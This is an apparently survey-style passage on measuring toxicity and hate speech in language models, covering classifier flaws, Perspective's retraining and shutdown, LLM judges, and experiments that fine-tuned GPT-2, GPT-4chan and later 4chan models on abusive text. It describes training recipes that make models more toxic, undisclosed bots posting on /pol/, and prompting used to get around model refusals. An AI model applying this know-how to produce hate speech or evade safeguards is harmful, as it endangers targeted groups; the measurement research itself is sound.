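The toxicity probability is a poor measure of large changes. If fine-tuning raised the rate of toxic continuations from 10% to 20% for every prompt, the toxic fraction would double, but the toxicity probability would only rise from 93% to 99.6%. A study of fine-tuning on abusive posts should therefore report the toxic fraction, even if it also gives the other two measures for comparison with earlier work.

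### What each classifier scores

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments. Gehman and colleagues describe the version they used as a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its eight scores cover toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat, identity attack, sexually explicit language and flirtation. The main toxicity score measures rudeness. Identity attack, which covers negative or hateful comments that target people because of their identity, comes closest to hate speech.

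Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective's public definition of toxicity differs from the instructions given to the people who labelled its training data. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people out of a discussion, but annotators could apply the label if either condition held. Toxic comments also may not drive people away. In an experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds.

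Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Jigsaw's Perspective API. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so it measures much the same kind of toxicity. They warn that it tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

The RoBERTa hate-speech classifier, another open model, comes from Dynabench, a platform where people write sentences meant to fool a model and developers then retrain the model on them. It gives a single score for hate, which makes it better than Detoxify's general score for counting attacks on groups, but it does not measure rudeness.

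Newer safety classifiers cover many kinds of harm. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen categories, including hate and harassment. Llama Guard from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google are language models that take a written policy along with the text and classify whether the text violates it. A researcher counting hate speech can put a definition of it in the policy. Two studies can therefore use the same model with different policies, which makes their results harder to compare.

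A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge. The researcher gives it a definition and a text and asks for a label or a rating. The judge can measure either rudeness or hate, depending on the instructions.

| Instrument | Rudeness | Attacks on groups |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | toxicity, insult | identity attack |
| Detoxify | toxicity, insult | identity attack |
| RoBERTa hate-speech classifier | no score | hate |
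| OpenAI moderation | harassment, in part | hate |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | depends on the policy | depends on the policy |
| Language model as judge | depends on the instructions | depends on the instructions |

### Agreement with human judges

Perspective was trained on comments written by people, and it appears to be less reliable on text from models. *RealToxicityPrompts* compared its scores with the judgements of three of the paper's authors on 100 documents from OpenWebText and 100 continuations by GPT-2. The correlation was 0.83 on the web text and 0.65 on GPT-2's output, and pairwise agreement was 88% and 80%. With 100 samples of each, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are about 0.76 to 0.88 and 0.52 to 0.75, so the drop is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

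Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind ran a larger comparison. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and reduced its toxicity in several ways, including filtering the training data with Perspective. For each version, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations. Versions with higher average Perspective scores tended to get higher average toxicity ratings from people, so the classifier was a reasonable guide to which version was more toxic overall.

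It was much less reliable for individual texts from the cleaned-up models. After the strongest interventions, human raters found most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 harmless. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones:

| True toxic rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9% | 68% |
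| 0.5% | 2.4% | 17% |

False alarms can also make a classifier understate how much fine-tuning has changed a model that produced little toxic text beforehand. If training on abusive posts raised the true rate of toxic continuations tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, the flagged rate would rise only about 2.5-fold, because most of the flags before training would be false alarms.

Human ratings are also imperfect. Agreement among the raters in Welbl and colleagues' study was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Welbl and colleagues consider this fair and similar to earlier work. They also noticed that the 20-token limit causes errors, because it often leaves too little text to judge and can cut a harmless word short so that the remaining letters spell a swear word. Perspective and the human raters tended to agree more often on longer continuations.

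### False alarms on identity words and dialect

Perspective's developers found in early tests that it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* and *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) both discuss this problem, and the second traces it to the training data. The labels were mostly correct, but most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to treat the identity words themselves as signs of toxicity.

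Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern in generated text. Of the continuations by their most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2% contained the word "gay". If fine-tuning makes a model mention gay people more often, its toxicity score could rise even if everything it writes about them is friendly.

*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) concludes that the Perspective classifier treats groups without bias, citing tests in which its AUC was between 0.96 and 1.0 for every identity term. That conclusion does not follow if, as seems likely, the developers calculated the AUC separately for each term. An AUC calculated this way shows only that toxic sentences about a group score higher than harmless sentences about the same group. If harmless sentences about one group all scored 0.6 and toxic ones 0.9, the AUC would be a perfect 1.0, but a threshold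 of 0.5 would flag every harmless sentence.

African American English causes similar errors. Gehman and colleagues estimated how likely each text was to be in this dialect and compared that estimate with the text's toxicity score. The correlation was 0.16 for prompts, 0.21 for the prompts' original continuations, and between 0.12 and 0.15 for text that three models wrote without a prompt. These correlations alone cannot separate bias from real differences in content.

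Welbl and colleagues tried to separate the two by using tweets as prompts. Their standard model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 after tweets in African American English and 0.59 after tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters gave the continuations almost equal average toxicity scores, 0.11 and 0.10, which suggests that the gap came from the classifier. But the human comparison was too small to confirm or rule out a gap of the size the classifier found. If prompts within each dialect were alike, these probabilities would correspond to rates of 5.0% and 3.5% per continuation, a difference of only 1.5 percentage points. The human comparison used 100 continuations per dialect, and its standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 4.5 points in the difference.

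Hartmann and colleagues also collect evidence that Perspective is biased between languages. In one study, it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Another study found that it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A model fine-tuned on abusive Hindi posts could therefore appear much less toxic than one fine-tuned on similar posts in English.

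### Missing context and arbitrary thresholds

The ToxiGen results showed that Perspective's general score misses most implicit hate, and scoring a continuation without its prompt makes the problem worse. If a prompt ends with "Never lend money to" and the model adds "Ruritanians, because you will not see it again", the continuation alone looks like a complaint about a debt. Welbl and colleagues avoided this by showing raters the prompt and asking whether the continuation added to its toxicity.

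Hartmann and colleagues cite research which found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation does not mention. The limit hardly matters for a 20-token continuation, but a 512-token continuation in English is usually about 2,000 characters long, so three quarters of it could go unscored if a researcher submitted it whole.

The threshold of 0.5 is a convention. Because of how the developers normalised Perspective's scores, a score of 0.5 does not mean that a model's continuation is as likely to be toxic as not. Other studies use 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues found that many do not report their threshold. One study they cite tried every threshold on congressional tweets that people had labelled for political incivility, and the best F1 score was only 0.33. Choosing a better threshold therefore cannot make up for using a score that measures something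 other than what the study intends to measure. Reporting the toxic fraction at several thresholds would at least show whether a finding depends on the threshold.

### Scores that changed after publication

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it, and offered no way to use an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring the *RealToxicityPrompts* data in February 2023. It reports that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, but the counts in its table, 21,744 and 11,676, give a drop of 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

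Many of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. The older version scored a sentence about an Indonesian football club, whose name includes a word with a sexual meaning in English, at 0.87, and the opening of a definition of arthropods at 0.84. The newer version scored them at 0.01 and 0.11. It also recognised swear words inside longer made-up words, which the older version had often missed.

The changes also affected results for models. Pozzobon's 2023 summary of the work reports that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 for the same continuations. A researcher who compared a new model's scores from 2023 with GPT-3's published scores from 2020 could have mistaken the change in scoring for an improvement in the model.

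HELM had been running for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues scored its continuations again. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. One of OpenAI's models moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. The order of the least toxic models changed little.

Updating only some of the scores causes a less obvious error. Many studies score new continuations but keep the 2020 labels that divide prompts into toxic and non-toxic. About half of the prompts in the "toxic" group are harmless by the newer standard, so models look better on toxic prompts than they would if the prompts were rescored too. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their continuations, record the date of scoring and rescore earlier models' continuations before comparing them with new ones. For fine-tuning studies, this means scoring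 the original and fine-tuned models' continuations at the same time.

### Grading a model with the tool that chose its data

Much research depended on Perspective. Of the 241 papers Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 18 critiqued the tool, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data.

Using the same classifier to select training data and to grade the resulting model can hide the classifier's errors. Gehman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on the 2% of a web corpus that Perspective scored as most toxic and another on the 2% it scored as least toxic, then graded both copies with Perspective. If the classifier wrongly flags a dialect, the "toxic" training data will contain too much of it, the fine-tuned model will write more of it, and the classifier will flag that as well. The measured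 effect of toxic fine-tuning would then include an effect of dialect. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that an evaluation tool should be independent of what it evaluates. Having people rate a sample, or using a classifier trained on unrelated labels, would show how much of the measured effect was real.

### Perspective's closure

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind and a change in its own mission. It offers no help with moving to another service.

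Once Perspective closes, researchers will no longer be able to follow the recommendation to rescore old continuations with its current version before every comparison. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers of new classifiers can use this archive to see how their scores differ from Perspective's, but it won't include scores for anything a model writes in 2027. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions for annotators.

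Researchers have set out ten requirements for a successor to Perspective and found that no available classifier meets the two most basic ones, a fixed version that others can cite and a clear account of what the score measures. Detoxify uses Jigsaw's vague definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind it can change without notice, the same problem researchers had with Perspective. With Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, researchers can keep a copy of the weights, but they also need to publish the exact policy they used.

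### Language models as judges

Many researchers have already replaced Perspective with a language model, an idea that predates Perspective's closure. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) compared Perspective with prompted versions of GPT-3 on a benchmark designed to expose Perspective's weaknesses, and found serious failures in several categories of toxic language. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration, rejected both Perspective and Detoxify because their scores reflect how likely a text is to be toxic, and had a language model rate severity from 1 to 5 instead.

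*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) is the most relevant validation for this subject because it tests a judge on text that language models wrote. The judge's labels matched the human labels in an existing dataset 86.4% of the time. Its F1 score for hate was 0.865, almost identical to the 0.864 of TweetHate, the best specialised classifier in the earlier study. The judge found 92% of the hateful texts, but 18% of the texts it flagged were not hateful, compared with 11% for TweetHate.

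The judge agreed with people on 87.6% of 900 newly generated texts. It labelled 58 texts as hateful that people had found harmless, and made the opposite mistake 19 times. It would therefore overestimate the rate of hate speech by about 4 percentage points. That matters little for a model that writes hate speech half the time, but the error could be larger than the true rate for a model that rarely does. For OPT, an older open model from Meta, most of the disagreements were false alarms.

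Other recent tests give similar or better results, but on easier or less relevant text. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human judgements on 93.25% of 400 outputs. It also correctly labelled 98.7% of the English HateCheck sentences and 93.3% of a similar set in Tamil. A high score on HateCheck is weak evidence that a judge is reliable, since Perspective's identity score also did very well on it but failed on random tweets. HateCheck has also been public for years, so a recent language model may have seen its sentences in training.

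In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed best with human labels of toxic social media posts, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.72. The researchers first had people write out the definition of toxicity and the rules for borderline cases, then gave GPT-5.4-mini the same text. Validation on people's posts may not carry over to a model's continuations, as Perspective's drop from 0.83 to 0.65 showed.

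How well a toxicity scorer works also depends on the language. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared several language models with a purpose-built toxicity classifier in nine languages, checking how well their scores correlated with human ratings. The classifier beat all the language models only in Chinese, and its correlations in the other languages were poor. This supports using language models as judges outside English, but it does not show that they are accurate enough to measure small changes.

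Cost can lead researchers to choose a weaker judge. In the immigration study, GPT-4.1-nano matched human ratings best, but the researchers used a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, because OpenAI's service cost nearly ten times as much. Another advantage of an open model is that nobody can change or withdraw a saved copy. Closed judges can disappear, as Perspective will, and studies that relied on them would then be hard to repeat.

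None of these tests used a model fine-tuned on a hateful forum, and a judge may not recognise such a forum's coded language and in-jokes, so hand-labelled samples from both the original and the fine-tuned model are still necessary. The old GPT-2 baseline of 0.48 is of little use for comparison with a new judge's scores, but GPT-2's weights are still public, so anyone can generate new continuations from it and have the same judge score both models.

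## Experiments that trained models on toxic and hateful text

Two experiments measured GPT-2 before and after training on toxic text, and in both it wrote far more toxic text afterwards. GPT-4chan, the best-known model trained on a hateful forum, has no comparable measurements. Researchers have also trained many generators on labelled hate speech, but mainly to improve detectors, so they seldom report how hateful the generators became.

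### GPT-2 and the most toxic web documents

Gehman and colleagues trained their toxic copy of GPT-2 as a reference point in a study of how to make the model less toxic. They trained it on the most toxic 2% of OpenWebText, a total of 151,913 documents. The documents' average toxicity score was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.497, so nearly all were above the usual 0.5 threshold for toxicity.

The researchers continued pretraining the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, for three epochs with 512 examples per update. If each document counted as one example, the run took only about 890 updates. They then tested the model using the procedure described in the previous section, and also without a prompt.

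| Starting text | Toxicity probability, before | Toxicity probability, after | Expected maximum, before | Expected maximum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Toxic prompts | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Gehman and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 on toxic documents and another on the least toxic ones. Perplexity on unseen text from GPT-2's original training corpus rose only slightly, from 18.04 to 18.53 for the toxic copy and 18.57 for the clean one, so a developer could not have told the two copies apart from these perplexities alone.

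The toxicity probability rose most without a prompt, partly because it cannot exceed 1, so on toxic prompts it could rise by at most 0.12. The rate of toxicity per continuation has more room to rise, and estimates of it also rose most without a prompt. Without a prompt, every sample comes from the same distribution, so the formula from the previous section gives the actual rate, which rose from 1.6% to 10.1%. With prompts, the formula gives only a minimum, because prompts differ. The minimum rose from 2.6% to 5.7% on non-toxic prompts and from 8.1% to 12.1% on toxic ones.

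The rest of the explanation is probably the context that a prompt provides. With no prompt, the model's only input is a marker for the start of a text. In the fine-tuning data, that marker presumably always came before the opening of a toxic document, so the test exactly repeats a context from training. A prompt taken from an ordinary web page has its own topic and tone, which also influence the model's predictions.

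This effect can be strong. Suppose that, without a prompt, the fine-tuned model would write half of its texts as abusive documents. If a neutral prompt is five times as common in ordinary documents as in abusive ones, then by Bayes' theorem the chance that the text is abusive falls to one in six. A toxic prompt raises that chance, but it already made the original model's continuations more toxic, so fine-tuning increased their toxicity less.

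Zhang and Wu found that newly learned preferences are strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, so position matters too. The prompts in this test average about twelve words, so a prompted continuation starts just after those tokens, while unprompted text starts at the first token.

### GPT-2 and abusive reader comments

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, also trained toxic models, so that they could subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model and make it less toxic. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 on comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 from Civil Comments, a public collection of scored reader comments. They trained for five epochs, with 32 examples per update.

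Each model then wrote 1,000 texts that began with "I don't care if this is controversial", a prefix chosen to make toxic output more likely. The researchers scored the texts with Detoxify and measured each model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Toxic outputs, before | Toxic outputs, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.7% | 62.9% | 25.2 | 28.1 |
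| GPT-2 Medium | 4.3% | 54.5% | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 57% | 16.4 | 16.6 |

With 1,000 samples, each figure for the trained models is uncertain by about 3 percentage points, so the gap between Medium and Large could be chance. Small seems to have become more toxic than the other two, though a second training run might change the order. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose by 12% in Small, 9% in Medium and 1% in Large, so the largest model learned to write abusive comments and still predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before.

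A control experiment showed that not just any change to the weights has this effect. When Ilharco and colleagues changed GPT-2 Large's weights by the same amount in a random direction, its toxicity and perplexity stayed the same.

The prefix was the same before and after training, so it cannot account for the increase. But the 57% rate was measured after a prefix that announced controversy, so it does not estimate how often the model would be toxic after a neutral prompt, such as a question about gardening. Ilharco and colleagues report similar trends with other prompts they tried in early experiments.

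The choice of classifier is another complication. One of the Jigsaw competitions behind Detoxify used Civil Comments, so depending on the version, the classifier may have been trained on the same collection as the models. It should be good at recognising abusive comments of this kind, but it might also flag harmless text that resembles them.

The smallest GPT-2, which both experiments included, wrote toxic text about 10% of the time without a prompt after training on web documents, and 63% of the time after training on comments. Differences in the prefix and the classifier explain some of that gap, and the training text probably explains much of the rest. A model that has learned its corpus well should be about as toxic as short passages from it. A reader comment that scores above 0.8 is short and often abusive throughout, while a long web document can score 0.59 and still consist mostly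 of ordinary sentences.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a model trained on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board (/pol/). He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on data from *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), an archive of 134.5 million posts from 2016 to 2019. The Next Web reports that he also built the board's thread structure into the system, so the model could join a discussion in the style of a real user.

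Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posted on /pol/ without identifying themselves. The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, gives the fullest account. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. According to *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, Kilcher claimed that they produced over a tenth of the board's posts that day. This is plausible, since the board usually gets about 150,000 posts a day, according to The Next Web.

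Many users were confused at first, but the bots' posting rate soon gave them away. This is weak evidence that individual posts looked authentic, because posts on the board are short and often strange, so a model's odd reply would not stand out much. The Gradient also found messages in which Kilcher's group planned a paper on the bots as a kind of Turing test, which checks whether people can tell a machine from a person. The group later dropped the plan.

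#### What Kilcher claimed for the model

In his video, Kilcher called the model "good, in a terrible sense" and said that it captured the board's offensiveness, nihilism and trolling. In *GPT-4chan*, his documentation of the model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, he reported one epoch of training, warned that offensive output was very likely, and advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits.

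Kilcher also proposed detecting toxicity by comparing how likely a text is under GPT-4chan and under GPT-J. This is the log-likelihood ratio described earlier, and it would need the same kind of control. He reported that first experiments looked promising.

Yannic Kilcher's most surprising claim about GPT-4chan, his version of GPT-J fine-tuned on 4chan posts, was that it was more truthful than GPT-J and GPT-3. He based this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The Gradient explains that the result is weak evidence of truthfulness because all of these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. Fine-tuning could therefore have raised GPT-J's score by making it forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly. Training on random strings might have raised it further.

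GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if it is irrelevant, so a model that ignores the question can score well. A version of GPT-3 graded the answers, and its training data probably included few answers in the style of 4chan. Kilcher later said that he had wanted to show a flaw in the benchmark. The Gradient's writer found no earlier instance of him presenting the result this way.

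#### No published toxicity score

Nobody appears to have published a toxicity score for GPT-4chan. The evaluation that ykilcher released compares it with GPT-J on general language tests. People who describe it as a hate-speech machine are judging from their reading of its posts and from the reputation of its training data.

*Raiders of the Lost Kek* reports that 37% of the posts in GPT-4chan's training corpus scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective. Next-token training moves a model towards the frequencies in its corpus, so, as a rough guess, a similar share of the new posts GPT-4chan starts might score above 0.5. Its sampling settings could raise or lower that share. Kilcher recommended a temperature of 0.8 and a nucleus cut-off, which favour common words, and some offensive words are common on /pol/.

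#### The dispute over the bots

Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times. Copies continued to circulate elsewhere. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, said that no human research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Mellor (2022) reported similar objections in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*.

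On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a letter condemning the deployment, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it. The signatories accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect such speech. They objected to the use of undisclosed bots on a board that people had linked to white supremacist violence.

Kilcher called the project a prank and argued that users of /pol/ expect both bots and foul language. He asked his critics for a concrete example of harm, or even a likely harm that GPT-2 or GPT-J could not also cause. The Gradient quotes Twitter users who also defended him, including one who argued that training such models must be acceptable for illustration and research.

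The Gradient replied that the lack of an example of abuse after a few days proves nothing, and that a ready-made model saves a would-be abuser the work of training one. It also pointed out that Kilcher could have shared the model with researchers on request, as he did with the logs of the bots' conversations.

Toxicity measurements would have helped to settle part of this argument. Kilcher's claim that GPT-4chan added little would be stronger if GPT-J wrote nearly as much hate speech after the same hostile prompts, and his critics would have a better case if GPT-4chan wrote much more, especially after harmless prompts. The measurements would not settle whether he should have experimented on people who had not agreed to take part.

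### Later models trained on 4chan

In *GPT4chan Series Release*, a developer who uses the name v2ray announced two successors, one with 8 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and one with 24 billion, built on a 2025 base model by Mistral. Their training data are mostly posts from 2023 and exclude /pol/. The developer's stated reasons include that 4chan contains coherent replies, that talking to an imitation of it is fun, and that the model's output can help people analyse the site.

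| | GPT-4chan | GPT4chan 8B and 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B; Mistral Small 24B |
| Posts | /pol/, 2016 to 2019 | other boards, mostly 2023 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | about 5 |
| Published toxicity score | none found | none in the announcement |

According to the training notes, v2AI trained *GPT4chan 24B* and *GPT4chan 8B* with the same recipe. Each model trained for 4,000 steps of 64 examples, or 256,000 examples in total. This took about five epochs, so the dataset had roughly 51,000 different examples, far fewer than the 3.3 million threads Kilcher used. Both models were trained with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen original weights at lower precision to save memory. v2AI also released the added weights as separate files.

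A prompt for either model begins with a board's code, such as "g" for technology. A researcher could therefore use one model to generate posts for different boards and compare how often the posts contain swearing or attacks on groups.

The missing /pol/ data could make these models useful for separating profanity from attacks on groups. Posts on other boards probably also contain plenty of profanity, but less racist politics. If so, fine-tuning on them should increase profanity more than attacks on groups. Testing this would require comparing GPT4chan 8B with plain Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing it with the original GPT-4chan would not be enough, because the two models also differ in starting weights, post dates and training methods.

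Claims about other hobbyist models are harder to interpret. The maker of *Assistant Pepe 70B*, a 2026 model, reports first place on the UGI benchmark and "next to no censorship", and sees the results as support for speculation that 4chan data make models more capable. But a model that rarely refuses requests doesn't necessarily produce much hate speech, since it could answer every request and still never insult anyone unless asked. There is also no way to know whether 4chan data affected Assistant Pepe's capability without a matching model trained on other informal text.

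In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a language model rewrote about 100,000 exchanges from /pol/ to remove the toxicity while keeping the facts. The researchers then fine-tuned Flash 8B, a small Google model, on the rewritten exchanges. The fine-tuned model correctly answered 92% of the questions on a quiz about facts from the original posts.

Fine-tuning also made Flash 8B sound more human. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was used to identify which responses came from a language model. It missed 4.2% of Flash 8B's responses before fine-tuning and 31% afterwards. Much of what makes a forum-trained model convincing may therefore come from the informal way people write on forums, which a model can learn without the abuse. For the same reason, how authentic GPT-4chan's posts seemed is poor evidence of how toxic they were.

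### Generators trained on labelled hate speech

Studies that build generators for hate-speech detectors choose their training text more precisely. They use posts that human annotators have labelled as hateful, usually under written instructions that distinguish hate from other offensive language. *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling* (2020) uses the method already described for Wullach and colleagues, with one pair of GPT-2 copies per dataset and a BERT classifier as the filter. Each copy wrote 600,000 short texts.

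They kept the datasets separate because each has its own sources, vocabulary and definition of hate. *Character-level HyperNetworks for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) used the same approach at a larger scale, with ten copies of GPT-2 for five datasets and 2 million texts per dataset.

The filter that Wullach and colleagues used classified only about a third of the hate-trained copies' texts as clearly hateful, even though the copies had trained only on hateful posts.

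There are several possible reasons for this. Each dataset had at most a few thousand hateful posts, which may be enough to teach a model the topics and tone of hate speech but not how to write a complete attack. Many words in a hateful post are ordinary, so a generated text can imitate the post closely and leave out the hostile part. The classifier surely made mistakes too. A third is still probably far more than the original GPT-2 would write from an empty prompt, but the size of the increase is unknown without a score for the original model.

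These researchers mainly wanted to know whether the synthetic posts improved detectors, which they did. A generator that fails two times in three is good enough for improving detectors, because a program can discard the failures and generate more. Studying what fine-tuning does to a model would require keeping and counting the rejected texts.

The Gradient compared GPT-4chan with four earlier studies of this kind and found that none of them had released a model trained to write hate speech. Publishing the method still helps anyone who wants to build such a model, but they have to train it themselves.

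#### A 2026 generator that starts from scratch

Instruction-tuned models tend to refuse requests for hateful examples or write bland ones, which has made this research harder. In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) give this as their reason for training their own small generators. They used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with a separate generator for each class of toxic text, such as racism or sexism.

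Each generator first learns to imitate real posts from its class by next-token prediction. It then trains against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to sort texts into the toxic classes, neutral text and fakes. Training alternates between two losses:

toxicity step: loss = highest cosine similarity between the generated text and any neutral example

authenticity step: loss = 1 − P(text is a real post from the intended class)

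A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists measures how close the texts are in meaning. An instruction-tuned model, such as Llama 3.2, writes the neutral examples. The first loss pushes the generator away from these examples, and the second keeps its text close to real posts. Li, Fillies and Paschke alternate between the losses because the two differ in scale and change at different rates during training, so any fixed weighting could let one dominate.

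The first loss measures toxicity only indirectly, by distance from neutral examples, and a sentence about an unrelated subject or plain nonsense can also be far from all of them. Only the discriminator links the text to a particular kind of hate, so the generator learns the discriminator's mistakes.

On four datasets, detectors trained with ToxiGAN's text had the best average F1 scores of all the methods compared, both across all classes and on the hateful ones. The comparison included text from current instruction-tuned models. The researchers needed carefully written prompts to get around the restrictions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, while Mistral 7B produced toxic examples from simpler instructions.

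How much refusals limit this work is therefore debatable. *PersonaHate* got all its samples by prompting off-the-shelf models, and refusals evidently vary with the model and the wording of the request. *ToxiGAN* suggests that training on real posts can still produce more useful examples, but an improvement in detectors is indirect evidence about the text. Detectors might improve because the synthetic posts are more varied, even if a smaller share of them is hateful.

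### Rude corpora and hateful corpora

The experiments differed in how they selected training text, so the models had different things to learn. Researchers used general toxicity scores to select both web documents and reader comments. Swearing and insults raise these scores sharply, so both corpora are probably skewed towards rude text.

Two documents that Gehman and colleagues reproduce from GPT-2's original training data show how a strict toxicity threshold can miss hateful text. One, which scored 0.84, uses a sexist insult, mocks the accent of a politician's wife and calls for her deportation. The other, from a banned white nationalist forum, scored 0.61 and, in fairly restrained language, accuses the press of being "anti White". Both would qualify for the toxic corpus, but a threshold of 0.8, which Ilharco and colleagues applied to comments, would exclude the second.

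/pol/ contains plenty of both rudeness and hate, in unknown proportions. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* reports seven of Perspective's scores for /pol/ posts, including profanity, insult and obscenity, but not identity attack. 27% of posts scored above 0.5 for severe toxicity, which is less sensitive to friendly swearing than the general toxicity score. That is not far below the 37% for general toxicity, so friendly swearing probably accounts for only a minority of the toxic posts. The 10-point difference is not a count of friendly posts, however, because the same score may not mean the same thing on both scales.

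Labelled hate-speech datasets are the most clearly hateful of these corpora, though their definitions of hate speech vary. One version that *ToxiGAN* used puts normal and offensive posts in the same neutral class, and its other classes cover general hate and attacks based on gender, race or religion. A generator trained on those hateful classes learns from posts that annotators labelled as attacks on groups, but it may also learn to swear, because many hateful posts contain swearing.

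None of the main before-and-after experiments measured hate speech and swearing separately in the models' output. Gehman et al. and Ilharco et al. reported general toxicity, and Wullach et al. filtered for hate without counting swear words. The study of Llama 2 13B and Reddit replies didn't measure them separately either.

*Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2025) applied Detoxify's separate labels, including obscenity, insult and identity attack, to 4chan posts. Researchers could score a model's continuations in the same way.

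### Results that cannot be compared

Each experiment used the same test before and after training, so it can show whether its own model changed. Figures from different experiments are much harder to compare.

| Training text | Start of the test text | Scored by | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic web documents | nothing, or half a sentence | Perspective | share of cases with at least 1 toxic continuation in 25 |
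| Civil Comments | one provocative prefix | Detoxify | share of single outputs |
| Labelled hate speech | nothing | BERT trained on hate labels | share rejected by a filter |
| /pol/ | threads on the live board | nobody | none |

Ilharco's fine-tuned model produced toxic text more often than Gehman's toxic model, although its headline figure is lower (57% against 93%). The 57% is the share of single outputs that were toxic. Gehman's 93% is the chance that at least one of 25 unprompted continuations was toxic, which corresponds to about 10% of single continuations. By that measure, Ilharco's original GPT-2 Large would already have scored about 71%, and the fine-tuned model almost 100%.

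Converting the figures removes only one of the differences between them. No formula can turn a Detoxify score into a Perspective score, and none can show what Gehman's model would have written after Ilharco's prefix. The BERT filter differs even more, because it was meant to detect hate and should not flag text that is merely rude. Its figure of one third and Ilharco's 57% describe different kinds of text, so they would not be comparable even if scores could be converted perfectly between classifiers.

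Before toxic training, the smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 18.0 in Gehman's experiment and 25.2 in Ilharco's, because Gehman's tested it on general web text and Ilharco's on Wikipedia. Training on toxic web documents raised Gehman's figure by 3%, and training on abusive comments raised Ilharco's by 12%. The larger rise could mean that Ilharco's training did more damage, or only that its test text was less similar to its training text.

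Newer models also start from a different baseline than GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues report toxicity probabilities on non-toxic prompts of 20.92% for Google's Gemma 7B and 10.33% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Bloom, an open multilingual model. GPT-2's was 48%, but some of the apparent improvement could come from the measurement, because Perspective has changed since then and the number of continuations may differ. On toxic prompts, Gemma and Bloom score 98.41% and 95.57% before any toxic fine-tuning. If someone repeated Gehman's experiment on Gemma 7B, the toxicity probability on those prompts could therefore rise by at most 1.59 percentage points, even if the model began to write several times as much toxic text.

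## Toxicity that rises after training on text that is not hateful

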